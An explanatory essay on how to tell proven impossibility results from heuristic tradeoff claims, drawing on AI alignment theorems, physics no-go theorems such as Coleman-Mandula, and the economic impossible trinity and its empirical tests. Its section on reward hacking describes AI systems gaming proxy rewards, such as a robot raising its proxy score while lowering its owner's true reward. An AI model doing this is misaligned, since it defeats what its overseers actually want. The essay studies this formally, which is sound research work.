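# How to tell a genuine impossibility result from a heuristic tradeoff claim in AI alignment

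## What is the difference between an impossibility and a tradeoff?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as the people it serves intend. Researchers repeatedly find that their goals for a system conflict. For example, a chatbot that refuses every dangerous request also refuses some harmless ones, and one that pleases the average user may offend a minority. Some researchers describe such a conflict as a trilemma, claiming that a system can have any two of three good properties but not all three.

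An impossibility result and a tradeoff claim can sound almost the same. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) showed that a system can have at most two of accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning. A rule of thumb among AI safety writers is that a system can be at most two of general, agentic (it pursues open-ended goals by its own actions) and aligned. Supporters of the rule cite question-answering systems, which are general and stay aligned because they take no actions of their own, and chess engines, which are agentic and stay aligned because they can only play chess.

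The claim about accuracy has a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know". People trust the system if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also has some chance of solving it. Now take any system A whose task is to judge whether computer programs eventually stop, and write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever; if A answers anything else, G stops at once. An accurate A can never answer "G stops", because that answer would make itself false. So G does stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and then has a proof that G stops, while A can never give that answer. (This version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices. The full proof drops both assumptions.)

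Better training cannot produce a system that is accurate, trusted and human-level in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, so it makes sense for a researcher to change the goal slightly. The rule about generality and agency is a rule of thumb with no comparable proof, so better training may be enough to overcome it.

### A picture with two goals

Many claims about tradeoffs in present-day systems concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) divides into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. They then ask people to pick the better answer in each of many pairs, and train a "reward model" to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its behaviour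 after the first stage.

Suppose a lab trains several chatbots this way and scores each from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on safety. Suppose also that no possible design can push the sum of the two scores above 1.5. The outcomes with a sum of exactly 1.5 form the frontier, where one score can rise only if the other falls. A chatbot with 0.75 on both is on the frontier, so it can gain 0.1 in helpfulness only by losing at least 0.1 in safety. A chatbot with 0.6 on both is below the frontier and has slack, which means both scores can still rise together.

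The lab can see only its own chatbots, not the frontier, where helpfulness and safety scores add up to the limit of 1.5. If one chatbot scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and another has the scores reversed, the lab can't conclude that more helpfulness requires less safety. Both chatbots total only 1.3, and a better method could bring the helpful one to 0.95 and 0.55, improving both scores. A gain on one goal requires a loss on the other, whatever the method, only for designs that have reached the limit. A list of existing systems that each lack something is therefore rather weak evidence that no system could have everything.

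An impossibility result is a proof that a set of premises and a set of goals cannot all hold together. A premise is any assumption the proof uses, stated or not. The goals are often perfect scores, so the proof rules out the corner of the square where both scores are 1. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes tradeoff theorems in much this way: no point on the frontier maximizes every component. How far the frontier lies from the corner is a separate question. If the limit on the sum were 1.98 instead of 1.5, perfection would still be impossible, but a chatbot could score 0.99 on both. The usual response to a theorem is therefore a relaxation, which is a weaker version of a goal or premise, such as "nearly always" in place of "always". A relaxed goal of 0.95 on both scores is achievable under a limit of 1.98 but not under a limit of 1.5.

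Relaxing a requirement does not always help. Panigrahy and Sharan also considered systems that only need to be calibrated, meaning that when such a system answers "stops" with probability p, the true chance that the program stops must be within 0.25 of p. Even with this generous margin, for every calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains. This is still a worst-case result, so it concerns the hardest instance of a problem and may be a poor guide to typical ones. Each such program defeats one particular system, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that the same system could solve a vast number of other instances. Measured by its average score, the system might be very close to the corner.

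### Five grades of claim

Claims that goals conflict differ in what supports them, and so in what would bring them down.

| Grade | What supports it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional theorem | A proof from definitions and accepted mathematics | An error in the proof. A real system that breaks a premise escapes the theorem without refuting it |
| Conditional result | A proof that also uses an unproved conjecture, such as P ≠ NP | An error in the proof, or a method that does what the conclusion forbids. If only the conjecture falls, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true |
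| Consequence of an empirical model | A derivation from premises about how some part of the world behaves | Observations that contradict the premises or the prediction |
| Measured regularity | Repeated measurements | Failed replications, or a design that beats the pattern |
| Heuristic | Experience, examples or intuition | A clear counterexample, once someone has fixed what the words mean |

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved an unconditional theorem about alignment. Developers who cannot write down exactly what they want give a system a proxy reward that roughly tracks the true one. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the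 attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner.

The proxy becomes hackable again once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. If it instead cleans the attic half of the time and does nothing the rest, it earns 0.5 on both, so the proxy reward rises while the owner's falls. The theorem generalises this to all policies, or rules for choosing actions, including random ones. Over this set, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each state, and unless one of those conditions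 holds, some small shift in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

Only an error in the proof could refute this result, but a developer can avoid its conditions by restricting the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues show that non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions exist for any finite set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition of hackability particularly strict and proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set of just two policies: a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the repaired proxy. This guarantee is much weaker than one that covers all policies.

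Conditional impossibility results look like unconditional ones, except that they include an "if". Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard when a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems. Most of them believe that some problems in this family have no fast method, a conjecture called P ≠ NP. Part of Sahoo and colleagues' argument is conditional in this way. They point out that finding the worst disturbance a system might face is NP-hard in general, which rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP.

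An empirical model's derivation can be flawless even if its premises describe the world badly. The best-known trilemma in economics, the impossible trinity of exchange rates, capital movements and monetary policy, is an empirical model in this sense. In AI, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) showed mathematically that optimising a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low if the proxy omits some features of the true goal. Skalse and colleagues observe that the derivation covers only environments with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. Whether a real deployment meets those conditions has to be checked.

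Researchers can measure a regularity without deriving it. Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and, according to Skalse and colleagues, found reward hacking in five. Other researchers have measured an "alignment tax", a loss of usefulness or reasoning ability after safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate language models, cites these measurements as a reason to score safety and usefulness together, but warns against assuming that the loss is unavoidable. That warning seems right, because each measurement comes from a particular training method and test.

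The last grade is the heuristic tradeoff claim. Probably the most famous example is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Brcic and Yampolskiy include it in a table of impossibility theorems of interest to AI researchers, but mark it as not proven. Heuristics are hard to refute because their terms can be reinterpreted. For example, a defender of the rule about generality, agency and alignment can answer any counterexample by saying that the system was not really general.

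You can't tell from a claim's name whether it is an impossibility result. Sahoo and colleagues present their "Alignment Trilemma" as a theorem, while *EvalSafetyGap* presents a claim of the same name as an engineering checklist and explicitly not as an impossibility result.

### Four claims in one

A trilemma about goals A, B and C consists of four claims: some system achieves A and B, some system achieves A and C, some system achieves B and C, and no system achieves all three. The first three claims make up its pairwise achievability. The trilemma fails if any of the four is false. A system that achieves all three goals would refute it, but so would a proof that no system can achieve both A and B. In that case, the conflict is between A and B alone, and a designer who gives up C still cannot have both.

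Under Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, a system can have *at most* two of the three properties. Whether it can have any particular pair is a separate question, and two of the pairs are easy to achieve. A system that always answers "don't know" is accurate, and people can safely trust it. A system that tosses a coin between "stops" and "runs forever" has some chance of being right about every program, so it meets the definition of human-level reasoning, and people could trust it by mistake. Neither system is useful. The remaining pair, accuracy and human-level reasoning without trust, is much harder to achieve, because the system must match every human proof and never be wrong. So summarizing the theorem as "pick any two" can hide large differences in how useful the pairs are.

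A trilemma must also apply the same standard to each pair of properties as to all three together. Sahoo and colleagues state their impossibility result for systems that perform acceptably under at least 99.9% of disturbances. Their example of a system that is both tractable and robust is current RLHF, whose robustness they put at roughly 80–90% on the same measure. This example does not show that a system can be tractable and also meet the 99.9% standard.

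### What a no-go theorem leaves open

Physicists have long experience with proofs of this sort, which they call no-go theorems. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) says physicists have a love-hate relationship with these theorems because they reduce the number of theories worth considering.

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, asked what physicists may conclude from a no-go theorem. Every such theorem seems to rule out some goal. It combines physical premises, the mathematics that represents them, and a framework for the argument, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a model. Together these either contradict the goal or allow it only if physicists drop a background assumption they are unwilling to give up. A contradiction shows that something must change but not what, so physicists can abandon the goal, drop a premise, change the framework or look for different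 mathematics. Even if they abandon the goal, weaker versions of it may still be possible, which is the relaxation described on the previous pages.

Dardashti's main case is a theorem about symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. External symmetries act on space and time, such as moving an experiment a metre to the left. Internal symmetries act on other properties, such as swapping protons for neutrons, which interact equally under the strong nuclear force. In the 1960s physicists wanted one larger symmetry that mixed the two kinds. They hoped it would explain the small difference in mass between the proton and the neutron and group particles with different spins into one family.

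After these attempts failed, physicists began to prove that they could not have succeeded. William McGlinn showed in 1964 that, under fairly restrictive algebraic assumptions, the two kinds of symmetry can coexist only without mixing. Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh weakened the assumptions in 1965 and found mixtures that were mathematically possible but physically unreasonable, including one that needed more than four dimensions. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula derived the same conclusion from five explicit conditions in S-matrix theory, which describes the outcomes of particle collisions. One condition was that only finitely many types of particle lie below any given mass, and another was that any two incoming waves scatter off each other at almost all energies. By Dardashti's account, this result finally ended the research programme.

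Within seven years, three groups had symmetries that mixed the two kinds: Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov, and Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino. Physicists now call these supersymmetries. Besides the five assumptions, Coleman and Mandula had assumed that symmetries form a Lie algebra, a structure whose elements combine through the commutator, XY − YX. The three groups instead used a graded Lie algebra, in which some elements combine through XY + YX. A graded Lie algebra can describe everything that a Lie algebra can, so they gave up nothing by switching. Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, more than a decade before the theorem.

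None of the three groups was trying to get around the Coleman-Mandula theorem, and none cited it in their first papers. Wess and Zumino noted only later, in a footnote, that their model seemed to violate it. The theorem was correct, but it proved impossibility only for Lie algebras, and readers had taken it to hold without that restriction.

Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", maps of what a theorist could vary. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) takes a similar view of a different theorem in quantum field theory, and values it for its concrete guidance on other ways to reach the goal. But Dardashti's examples are mostly theorems that physicists did get around, so they can't show how often that is possible. Theorems also differ in how many ways there are around them. An obvious way around Skalse and colleagues' theorem is to drop its premise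 that the system may adopt any policy. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem leaves fewer options. A developer could train a successor to A that gives the right answer about G, but the same construction then yields a new program that defeats the successor, and the argument covers anything that runs as a program, so the remaining option is to change the definitions.

Experts sometimes disagree about what a proof established. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof about quantum mechanics. For thirty years, many physicists took it to rule out hidden variables, which are unknown properties that would determine the results of quantum measurements in advance. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had assumed his conclusion, and John Bell's criticism in 1966 made the proof notorious. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, replied that Bell had misconstrued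 the argument. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, defended Hermann and Bell, while *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021) sides with Bub.

### Unproved claims that turn out to be true

A claim that is only a heuristic can still be true. Its grade describes the support it has today, and more support can arrive quickly. In August 2026, Aaronson reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was parallel repetition for quantum games, which asks how fast the chance of success falls when two players who share quantum entanglement must win many copies of a game at once. Another concerned the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that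 the new part of this second result was removing an assumption from the proof that even approximate answers are hard to find. The proof no longer needs a conjecture like the unique games conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of a certain kind of puzzle.

Other conjectures turn out to be false. In 1946 Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The conjecture remained open until May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample, according to Quanta Magazine.

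Goodhart's law can be true or false depending on how it is formalized. In one version, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, leaving aside constant rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved this for the set of all policies, but it is false for a finite set, as the robot with the two-room proxy shows.

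## How is the impossible trinity derived?

The impossible trinity is the claim that a country can have at most two of three things: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy. A country with a fixed exchange rate, or peg, promises to hold its currency at a stated price in another currency. Capital moves freely if anyone may borrow, lend and buy assets across the border. Monetary policy is independent if the central bank sets interest rates to suit conditions at home, for example by cutting them in a recession. Governments have good reasons to want all three. *The International Policy Trilemma in the Post-Bretton Woods Era* (Mandilaras, 2014) points out that a peg can steady inflation expectations, free movement of capital brings in investment, and independent monetary policy lets the central bank respond to shocks.

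### Origins

According to The Economist's *Two out of three ain't bad* (2016), John Maynard Keynes described the conflict in 1930 as a choice between only two goals, stable currencies and local control of interest rates, because he took it for granted that capital could move. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Marcus Fleming and Robert Mundell, developed the formal models. Boughton (2003), in *On the Origins of the Fleming-Mundell Model*, concludes that they worked independently, because Fleming had largely finished his paper before the two met in 1961. Fleming's *Domestic Financial Policies under Fixed and under Floating Exchange Rates* (1962) showed that increasing the money supply has a stronger effect under a floating exchange rate than under a fixed one.

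In *Capital Mobility and Stabilization Policy under Fixed and Flexible Exchange Rates*, first published in 1963, Mundell (1968) took the extreme case of a country that can't keep its interest rate different from the rate abroad. He found that monetary policy in such a country has no lasting effect on income under a fixed exchange rate. He admitted that his assumption overstated the case and called his conclusions "black and white rather than dark and light grey". Boyer and Young (2005), in *Mundell's International Economics*, note that Fleming had covered the same extreme case and that Mundell later switched to models in which capital could not move at all.

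Few governments had to worry about the impossible trinity in the 1960s, because little capital crossed borders. Rudiger Dornbusch introduced the term "Mundell-Fleming model" only in 1976, and The Economist credits "policy trilemma" to a 1997 paper by Maurice Obstfeld and Alan Taylor, which became *The Great Depression as a Watershed* (1998).

### The derivation

An investor with money to lend for a year can lend it at home or abroad. A foreign loan earns the foreign interest rate, plus a gain if the home currency loses value in the meantime, because the foreign money then buys back more of it. Investors who can choose freely will lend at home only if the home rate makes up for both. They may also want something extra for holding an asset that they consider riskier. This gives a relation that economists call interest parity:

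home rate = foreign rate + expected depreciation + risk premium

If the foreign rate is 5%, and investors expect the home currency to fall by 2% over the year and want 1% for the risk, the home rate has to be about 8%. (The exact formula multiplies growth factors instead of adding percentages, but the difference is small at rates like these.)

Now suppose the country has a peg that everyone trusts, so expected depreciation is zero. If there is also no risk premium, the home interest rate must equal the foreign rate, and the central bank cannot set it independently. *A tale of two trilemmas* gives essentially this proof in two lines.

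The proof rests on arithmetic, arbitrage and belief. The arithmetic can't fail, since the return on a foreign loan in home currency always depends on the foreign rate and the exchange rate. The parity equation can also be made true by definition, if "risk premium" means any gap that is left over, but then it rules nothing out. A country with a firm peg and open to capital flows could have a home rate of 2% against a foreign rate of 5%, and the premium would be −3%. To get a trilemma from the equation, an economist has to add the assumption that investors would not accept such a premium.

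Arbitrage is the premise that investors can move money to wherever it earns more, and that they move enough to close the gap in returns. Laws, taxes and fees can make it fail. Economists can test it without knowing what investors expect by using forward contracts, which set the exchange rate for a later trade in advance. Obstfeld and Taylor compare lending pounds in London with exchanging them for dollars, lending the dollars in New York and selling the proceeds forward for pounds. If capital is perfectly mobile and there is no risk of default, both earn the same return.

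The premise about belief is that investors expect the peg to last and consider home and foreign assets equally good. Mundell assumed both. This premise is probably the most fragile part of the derivation, because a government can open its borders to capital by law but can't make investors trust its promise to keep the peg.

Mundell also assumed that the country was too small to affect interest rates elsewhere. Without this premise, the two rates still have to be equal, but the foreign rate may be the one that adjusts. The United States was in this position under the Bretton Woods system, from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s. Other countries pegged their currencies to the dollar, and *International Monetary Relations* (Obstfeld and Taylor, 2017) observes that this gave the United States disproportionate power over monetary conditions everywhere. So the impossible trinity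 constrains the countries that peg much more than it constrains the country they peg to.

Mundell himself trusted that his assumptions implied his conclusions, but called applying the model to practical policy "a jump".

### What happens to a country that tries to have all three

Suppose the foreign interest rate is 5%, and a country with a peg and open to capital flows wants a rate of 2%. An investor borrows 10 billion of the home currency at 2%, exchanges it for foreign currency and lends that at 5%. As long as the peg holds, the investor gains 300 million a year. Other investors will do the same.

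Each of them sells home currency, which would push its price below the peg. To prevent this, the central bank has to buy the currency with its foreign reserves. Every purchase takes home currency out of circulation, and as money becomes scarcer the home interest rate rises. This goes on until the rate reaches 5% and the profit disappears. The money supply is then back where it began, and the central bank has only, in Mundell's words, "traded domestic assets for foreign assets".

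The central bank can resist by creating new money to buy bonds, which replaces the money it has just withdrawn. This response, called sterilization, keeps the home rate at 2%, but it also keeps the 300 million profit available to the next investor. If the bank has reserves worth 60 billion, six loans of 10 billion use them up. Mundell showed that this process has no equilibrium and speeds up until the reserves are gone. Investors also have a reason to hurry as the reserves run low. If the peg breaks and the currency falls by 20%, a debt of 10 billion costs only 8 billion to repay, measured at the old exchange rate, which is a gain of 2 billion on top of the interest.

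A country that wants a higher interest rate than the rest of the world can hold its peg more easily than one that wants a lower rate, at least outside Mundell's extreme case. With 8% at home and 5% abroad, money flows in, and the central bank buys it with its own currency. It can always create more of that currency, whereas a bank defending a lower rate can run out of foreign reserves. Sterilizing the purchases is still expensive, because the bank sells bonds that pay 8% while holding reserves that earn 5%. On reserves of 100 billion, this costs 3 billion a year.

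### A country for each pair

The claim that any two of the goals can be achieved together is well supported, because governments have maintained each pair for years.

Before the euro, the Netherlands chose a peg and free movement of capital. It tied its currency to the Deutschmark and followed the interest rates of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. According to The Economist, Wim Duisenberg, the head of the Dutch central bank, was nicknamed "Mr Fifteen Minutes" for how fast he copied German changes. The Dutch lost little by this, since their economy rose and fell with Germany's. They could also still use taxes and public spending, which in Mundell's model work better under a peg. Higher spending pushes interest rates up and attracts foreign capital, and the central bank has to create new money to buy the incoming currency.

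Canada let its currency float from 1950 to 1962, which allowed it to combine free movement of capital with a monetary policy of its own. Blocking the flow of money across the American border was impractical anyway. When a central bank in this position loosens policy, capital leaves and the currency falls, but the fall makes exports cheaper and so raises employment. (The economist Hélène Rey has since argued that a floating rate gives a country less autonomy than this suggests.)

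For years, China maintained both a currency peg and its own monetary policy by restricting capital flows. From the late 1990s until July 2005, it held the yuan at about 8.28 to the dollar. Between 2000 and 2003, the Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1%, while China's benchmark rate for one-year loans fell only from 5.85% to 5.31%. The Economist argued in 2016 that if China frees its capital flows, it will have to accept a volatile yuan.

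Each of these pairs is worth having, so "pick two" is a fair summary of a government's options. A system that tosses a coin also has two of Panigrahy and Sharan's three properties, but that pair is not worth having.

### How much room does a relaxation buy?

A government can relax the peg by letting its currency move within a band. If the band is ±1%, as the Bretton Woods rules allowed, investors who trust it can expect the currency to move by at most 2%, from one edge to the other. By interest parity, the home rate for one-year loans can differ from the foreign rate by up to about 2 percentage points. The limit is about 8 points at an annual rate for three-month loans, and about 0.2 points a year for ten-year loans.

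So even a narrow band gives a central bank considerable control over short-term rates and almost none over long-term ones. The bank also can't keep its rate different from the foreign rate indefinitely. To keep its one-year rate 2 points below the foreign rate, the bank must let the currency drop to the weak edge of the band, so that investors expect it to recover. A year later, if they were right, the currency is at the strong edge and can't rise any further, so the home rate can no longer be lower than the foreign one.

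Capital controls weaken the arbitrage premise, and a tax on money leaving the country works much like an exchange-rate band. With a tax of 1%, a one-year foreign loan at 5% earns about 4%, so the home rate can be 4%. On a ten-year loan, the same tax allows a gap of only 0.1 percentage points a year. An outright ban allows a larger gap as long as people obey it, but importers can get around it by overstating what they paid for foreign goods and leaving the difference abroad. Controls were widespread under Bretton Woods, yet Obstfeld and Taylor say only that countries could use monetary policy for their own goals "to some degree". Controls also keep capital away from the places where it would earn most.

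Spending reserves delays the constraint without changing any of the premises. A country that loses 5 billion a month can hold out for a year with 60 billion and for two years with 120 billion. Mandilaras points out that reserves of any size can run out, so the constraint should eventually bind. But two years may be enough for a government if the recession ends before then.

Parity may also not hold exactly. Fees can make small differences in interest rates not worth pursuing, and some investors may prefer home bonds even at a lower return. But a gap between two rates does not by itself give a central bank independence. If investors always accept 1 percentage point less on a country's bonds, its rate is 4% when the foreign rate is 5% and 6% when the foreign rate is 7%, so the central bank still has no control over it.

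A gap between home and foreign interest rates can even be a sign that the peg is weak. If investors see a one-in-ten chance that the currency will fall by 20% within a year, they expect an average loss of 2% and want a home rate 2 points higher to make up for it. Mandilaras cites work by Bleaney and colleagues in which pegs without capital controls seemed to leave more independence than the trilemma allows. The results fitted the trilemma better once the researchers accounted for doubts about the pegs.

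According to VoxEU, governments can "round the corners" of the triangle with intermediate policies, including soft pegs and temporary, narrow capital controls. These policies do not refute the strict form of the impossible trinity, which concerns a completely fixed exchange rate and completely free capital movement.

### The crisis of 1992

In the early 1990s, members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism kept their currencies within bands around agreed rates. Britain had freed capital movements in 1979, and it joined the mechanism in October 1990 at 2.95 Deutschmarks to the pound, with a band of ±6%. Germany then raised its interest rates to hold down inflation after reunification, while Britain was in recession and needed lower ones. By the summer of 1992 the British rate was 10%, close to the German level, and British unemployment was also near 10%.

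The British government wanted to keep the pound in its band and the border open to capital without raising rates further. Investors could see that higher rates would hurt homeowners, many of whom had variable-rate mortgages, and they doubted that the government would raise rates enough to defend the pound. On 16 September they sold pounds in enormous quantities. The Bank of England spent billions from its reserves, raised its rate from 10% to 12%, and announced a further rise to 15% for the next day.

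Interest parity explains why this did not help. Suppose an investor thought there was an even chance of the pound falling 10% within a month. The expected loss was 5%, while raising the annual rate from 10% to 15% paid only about 0.4% more a month. To make up for the loss, the annual rate would have had to rise by about 60 percentage points. Britain left the mechanism that evening. The 15% rate never took effect, and by the end of January 1993 the British rate was 6%.

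Other governments made different choices. The Dutch kept following the Bundesbank and kept their peg. Spain devalued by 5% and then temporarily restricted capital flows. Sweden, which had pegged its currency without being a member, raised its overnight rate to 500%, or almost 10% a week, and held its peg until November.

It's less clear that the pound had to fall when it did. Speculators may anticipate a devaluation that is coming anyway, or they may cause one by expecting it, and Obstfeld and Taylor allow for both in discussing adjustable pegs. France came under a similar attack a week later and kept its peg with heavy support from the Bundesbank. After another round of attacks in the summer of 1993, the members widened most of the bands to ±15%. A band that wide allows one-year interest rates to differ by roughly 30 percentage points, which removes nearly all of the conflict with monetary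 policy but leaves the exchange rate mostly unfixed.

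## What did economists find when they tested the impossible trinity?

The derivation of the impossible trinity implies that if a country has a trusted peg and lets capital move freely, its interest rate should move one for one with the rate in the base country, the one whose currency it pegs to. A country that floats its currency or restricts capital should be able to ignore the base country's rate. Most tests support the impossible trinity, but they find much smaller differences between the two groups of countries than the theory suggests, and economists still disagree about how much freedom a floating exchange rate gives a country to set its own interest rate.

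### Pegs and floats since 1973

Shambaugh (2004), in *The Effect of Fixed Exchange Rates on Monetary Policy*, compared interest rates in 103 countries between 1973 and 2000. Some governments declare a peg and don't keep it, and others keep one without declaring it, so he identified pegs by how exchange rates moved. He counted a currency as pegged in a given year if it stayed within a band of ±2% against the base currency, or if it moved in only one month of the year. His classifications differed from the official ones in about 12% of cases.

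He then fitted a straight line to the yearly changes in interest rates:

change in local rate = a + B × change in base rate + error

The slope B is how far the local rate moves, on average, when the base rate moves by 1 percentage point. A perfectly trusted peg with no band and no obstacles to capital would give a slope of 1. Shambaugh used changes instead of levels because interest rates drift for years, and two drifting series can look related when they aren't. The regression's R² is the share of the variation in local rates that the base rate accounts for.

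When the base country raised its interest rate by 1 percentage point, pegged countries raised theirs by an average of 0.46 points (R² = 0.19) and unpegged countries by 0.27 points (R² = 0.01). In some countries the recorded rate never changed for long periods, most likely because officials, not a market, set it. Without those countries, the slopes were 0.59 for pegged countries and 0.28 for unpegged ones.

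Shambaugh considers the R² in some ways more relevant than the slope. A central bank may respond a little to the base country's interest rate and still be free to change its own rate for other reasons, and in unpegged countries nearly all of the variation came from something other than the base rate. But a low R² doesn't prove that the central bank was in control. If nervous investors push a country's interest rate up and down, the base rate will explain little of the movement, even though the country has no more freedom. Shambaugh acknowledges that other external forces may have affected rates.

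Interest rates can also move together because economies do. If Germany and the Netherlands boom at the same time, both central banks will want higher rates, with or without a peg. Shambaugh therefore added other variables to the regression, including the level of industrialization, trade with the base country, foreign debt and a separate term for each year to absorb worldwide shocks. In one version, a developing country with a floating currency and capital controls would raise its rate by about 0.1 points for each one-point rise in the base country's rate. The increase would be 0.5 points with a peg and controls, and 0.8 with a peg and no controls. The effect of the peg remained after most of these additions, but it was not statistically significant in a version that allowed for both worldwide shocks and trade with the base country.

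The results also depend on what counts as a peg. The pattern was stronger with labels by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who looked at black-market exchange rates as well as official ones. The slope was 0.58 for pegs, 0.49 for pegs that the government adjusts gradually, and 0.20 for managed floats. The pattern did not appear with labels by Eduardo Levy-Yeyati and Federico Sturzenegger, who can count a currency as pegged when the government trades heavily to support it, even if the exchange rate moves. Since the trilemma concerns exchange rates that actually stay fixed, Shambaugh's labels seem better suited to testing it.

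### Three monetary eras

In *The Trilemma in History* (2004), Obstfeld, Shambaugh and Taylor ran the same regression on data going back to 1870. They describe the study as covering more than 130 years, but the data come from three separate periods with gaps between them.

| Period | Base country | Slope for pegs (R²) | Slope for other currencies (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard, 1870–1914 | Britain | 0.52 (0.41) | 0.05 (0.00) |
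| Bretton Woods, 1959–1970 | United States | −0.26 (0.04) | Too few cases |
| After Bretton Woods, 1973–2000 | Mostly the United States, Germany or France | 0.46 (0.19) | 0.27 (0.01) |

The Bretton Woods years are the most informative, because nearly every country had a peg and capital controls were widespread. Interest rates in these countries did not follow the American rate. Under the gold standard, when capital moved freely, interest rates in countries with pegs did follow the British rate. Both results fit the trilemma. But Obstfeld and colleagues had no consistent records of capital controls before 1973, so they assumed that every country was open to capital flows under the gold standard and that none was under Bretton Woods. Any other difference between the two periods could in principle explain why interest rates behaved differently.

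Even under the gold standard, the slope for pegs was only about a half. To find out whether this contradicts the trilemma, Obstfeld and colleagues simulated a country that keeps its currency within a band of ±1% that investors fully trust. The simulated central bank used the small freedom within the band to soften changes in the foreign rate. Over 1,000 runs of 30 years each, the average slope was 0.56, and the typical R² was 0.12. When they let the currency float, the slope was 0.37. So a working peg with a narrow band should produce a slope of about a half.

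The simulated difference between peg and float, 0.19, matches the data for 1973–2000. The match is partly luck, because when the simulated bank softened foreign changes more aggressively, the slopes dropped to 0.34 with the band and 0.00 without it, a difference of 0.34. The slope therefore depends on what a central bank wants to do as well as what it can do, so it is a poor measure of freedom without something to compare it with.

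Obstfeld and colleagues also used monthly data to estimate how quickly a local interest rate returned to its usual relationship with the base rate after a shock. In countries with pegs, the local rate closed an average of 27% of the gap each month under the gold standard, 11% under Bretton Woods and 19% after 1973. In countries that floated for at least ten years after 1973, it closed only 6%. At these average speeds, half the gap would close in about three months under a post-1973 peg and about eleven months under a float. Most of the floats showed no statistically clear long-run relationship with the base rate.

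Finally, Obstfeld and colleagues pooled the three periods and sorted countries by exchange rate regime and capital controls. Pegs with open capital markets had the highest slope, 0.61, followed by floats with open capital markets at 0.53, pegs with controls at 0.36, and floats with controls at 0.15. Although the open floats had almost as high a slope as the open pegs, their R² was much lower (0.06 against 0.30). They concluded that a country has full autonomy when it combines a floating exchange rate with capital controls, and loses some autonomy if it gives up either one.

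Countries with floating exchange rates and open capital markets still tended to move their interest rates with the base country's. This is a significant change to the strict trilemma, in which floating is enough to make monetary policy independent. Some countries clearly did combine open capital markets with independent monetary policy, but floating did not guarantee it.

### Do the three goals add up to a constant?

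Joshua Aizenman, Menzie Chinn and Hiro Ito tried to test the tradeoff itself. They gave each country a yearly score from 0 to 1 for each goal. The score for monetary independence is high if the country's interest rate has a low correlation with the base country's, the score for exchange-rate stability is high if the exchange rate varies little from month to month, and the score for financial openness depends on the country's legal restrictions on capital. If governments have to trade these goals against each other, some weighted sum of the scores should be roughly the same everywhere. So they regressed a constant on the three scores:

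1 = a × independence + b × stability + c × openness + error

The regression has no intercept, because an intercept alone would fit the constant outcome perfectly, whatever the countries' scores. The fit was very good, and Aizenman, Chinn and Ito took this as evidence that countries face the tradeoff.

A good fit in this regression is much less impressive than it sounds. Without an intercept, R² measures how close the weighted sum comes to 1 compared with a prediction of zero, and almost any set of positive scores does better than zero. Suppose the three scores have nothing to do with each other, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each score then has an average of 1/2, its square has an average of 1/3, and the product of two different scores has an average of 1/4. By symmetry, the best weights are all equal to some number w, and the least-squares condition is

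1/2 = w × (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4)

which gives w = 0.6. The R² equals the average of the weighted sum, 0.6 × 3 × 1/2, or 0.90.

There is no tradeoff in this example. A country with 0.95 on all three goals is as likely as one with 0.95 on two goals and 0.05 on the third, and the weighted sum can be anything from 0 to 1.8. If the scores cluster more closely around the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.29, the R² rises to 0.95, still without any tradeoff. To show that a constraint exists, a researcher would have to find that the real scores fit better than unrelated ones. One way to test this is to shuffle each goal's scores separately among the countries, which destroys any tradeoff, and run the regression again.

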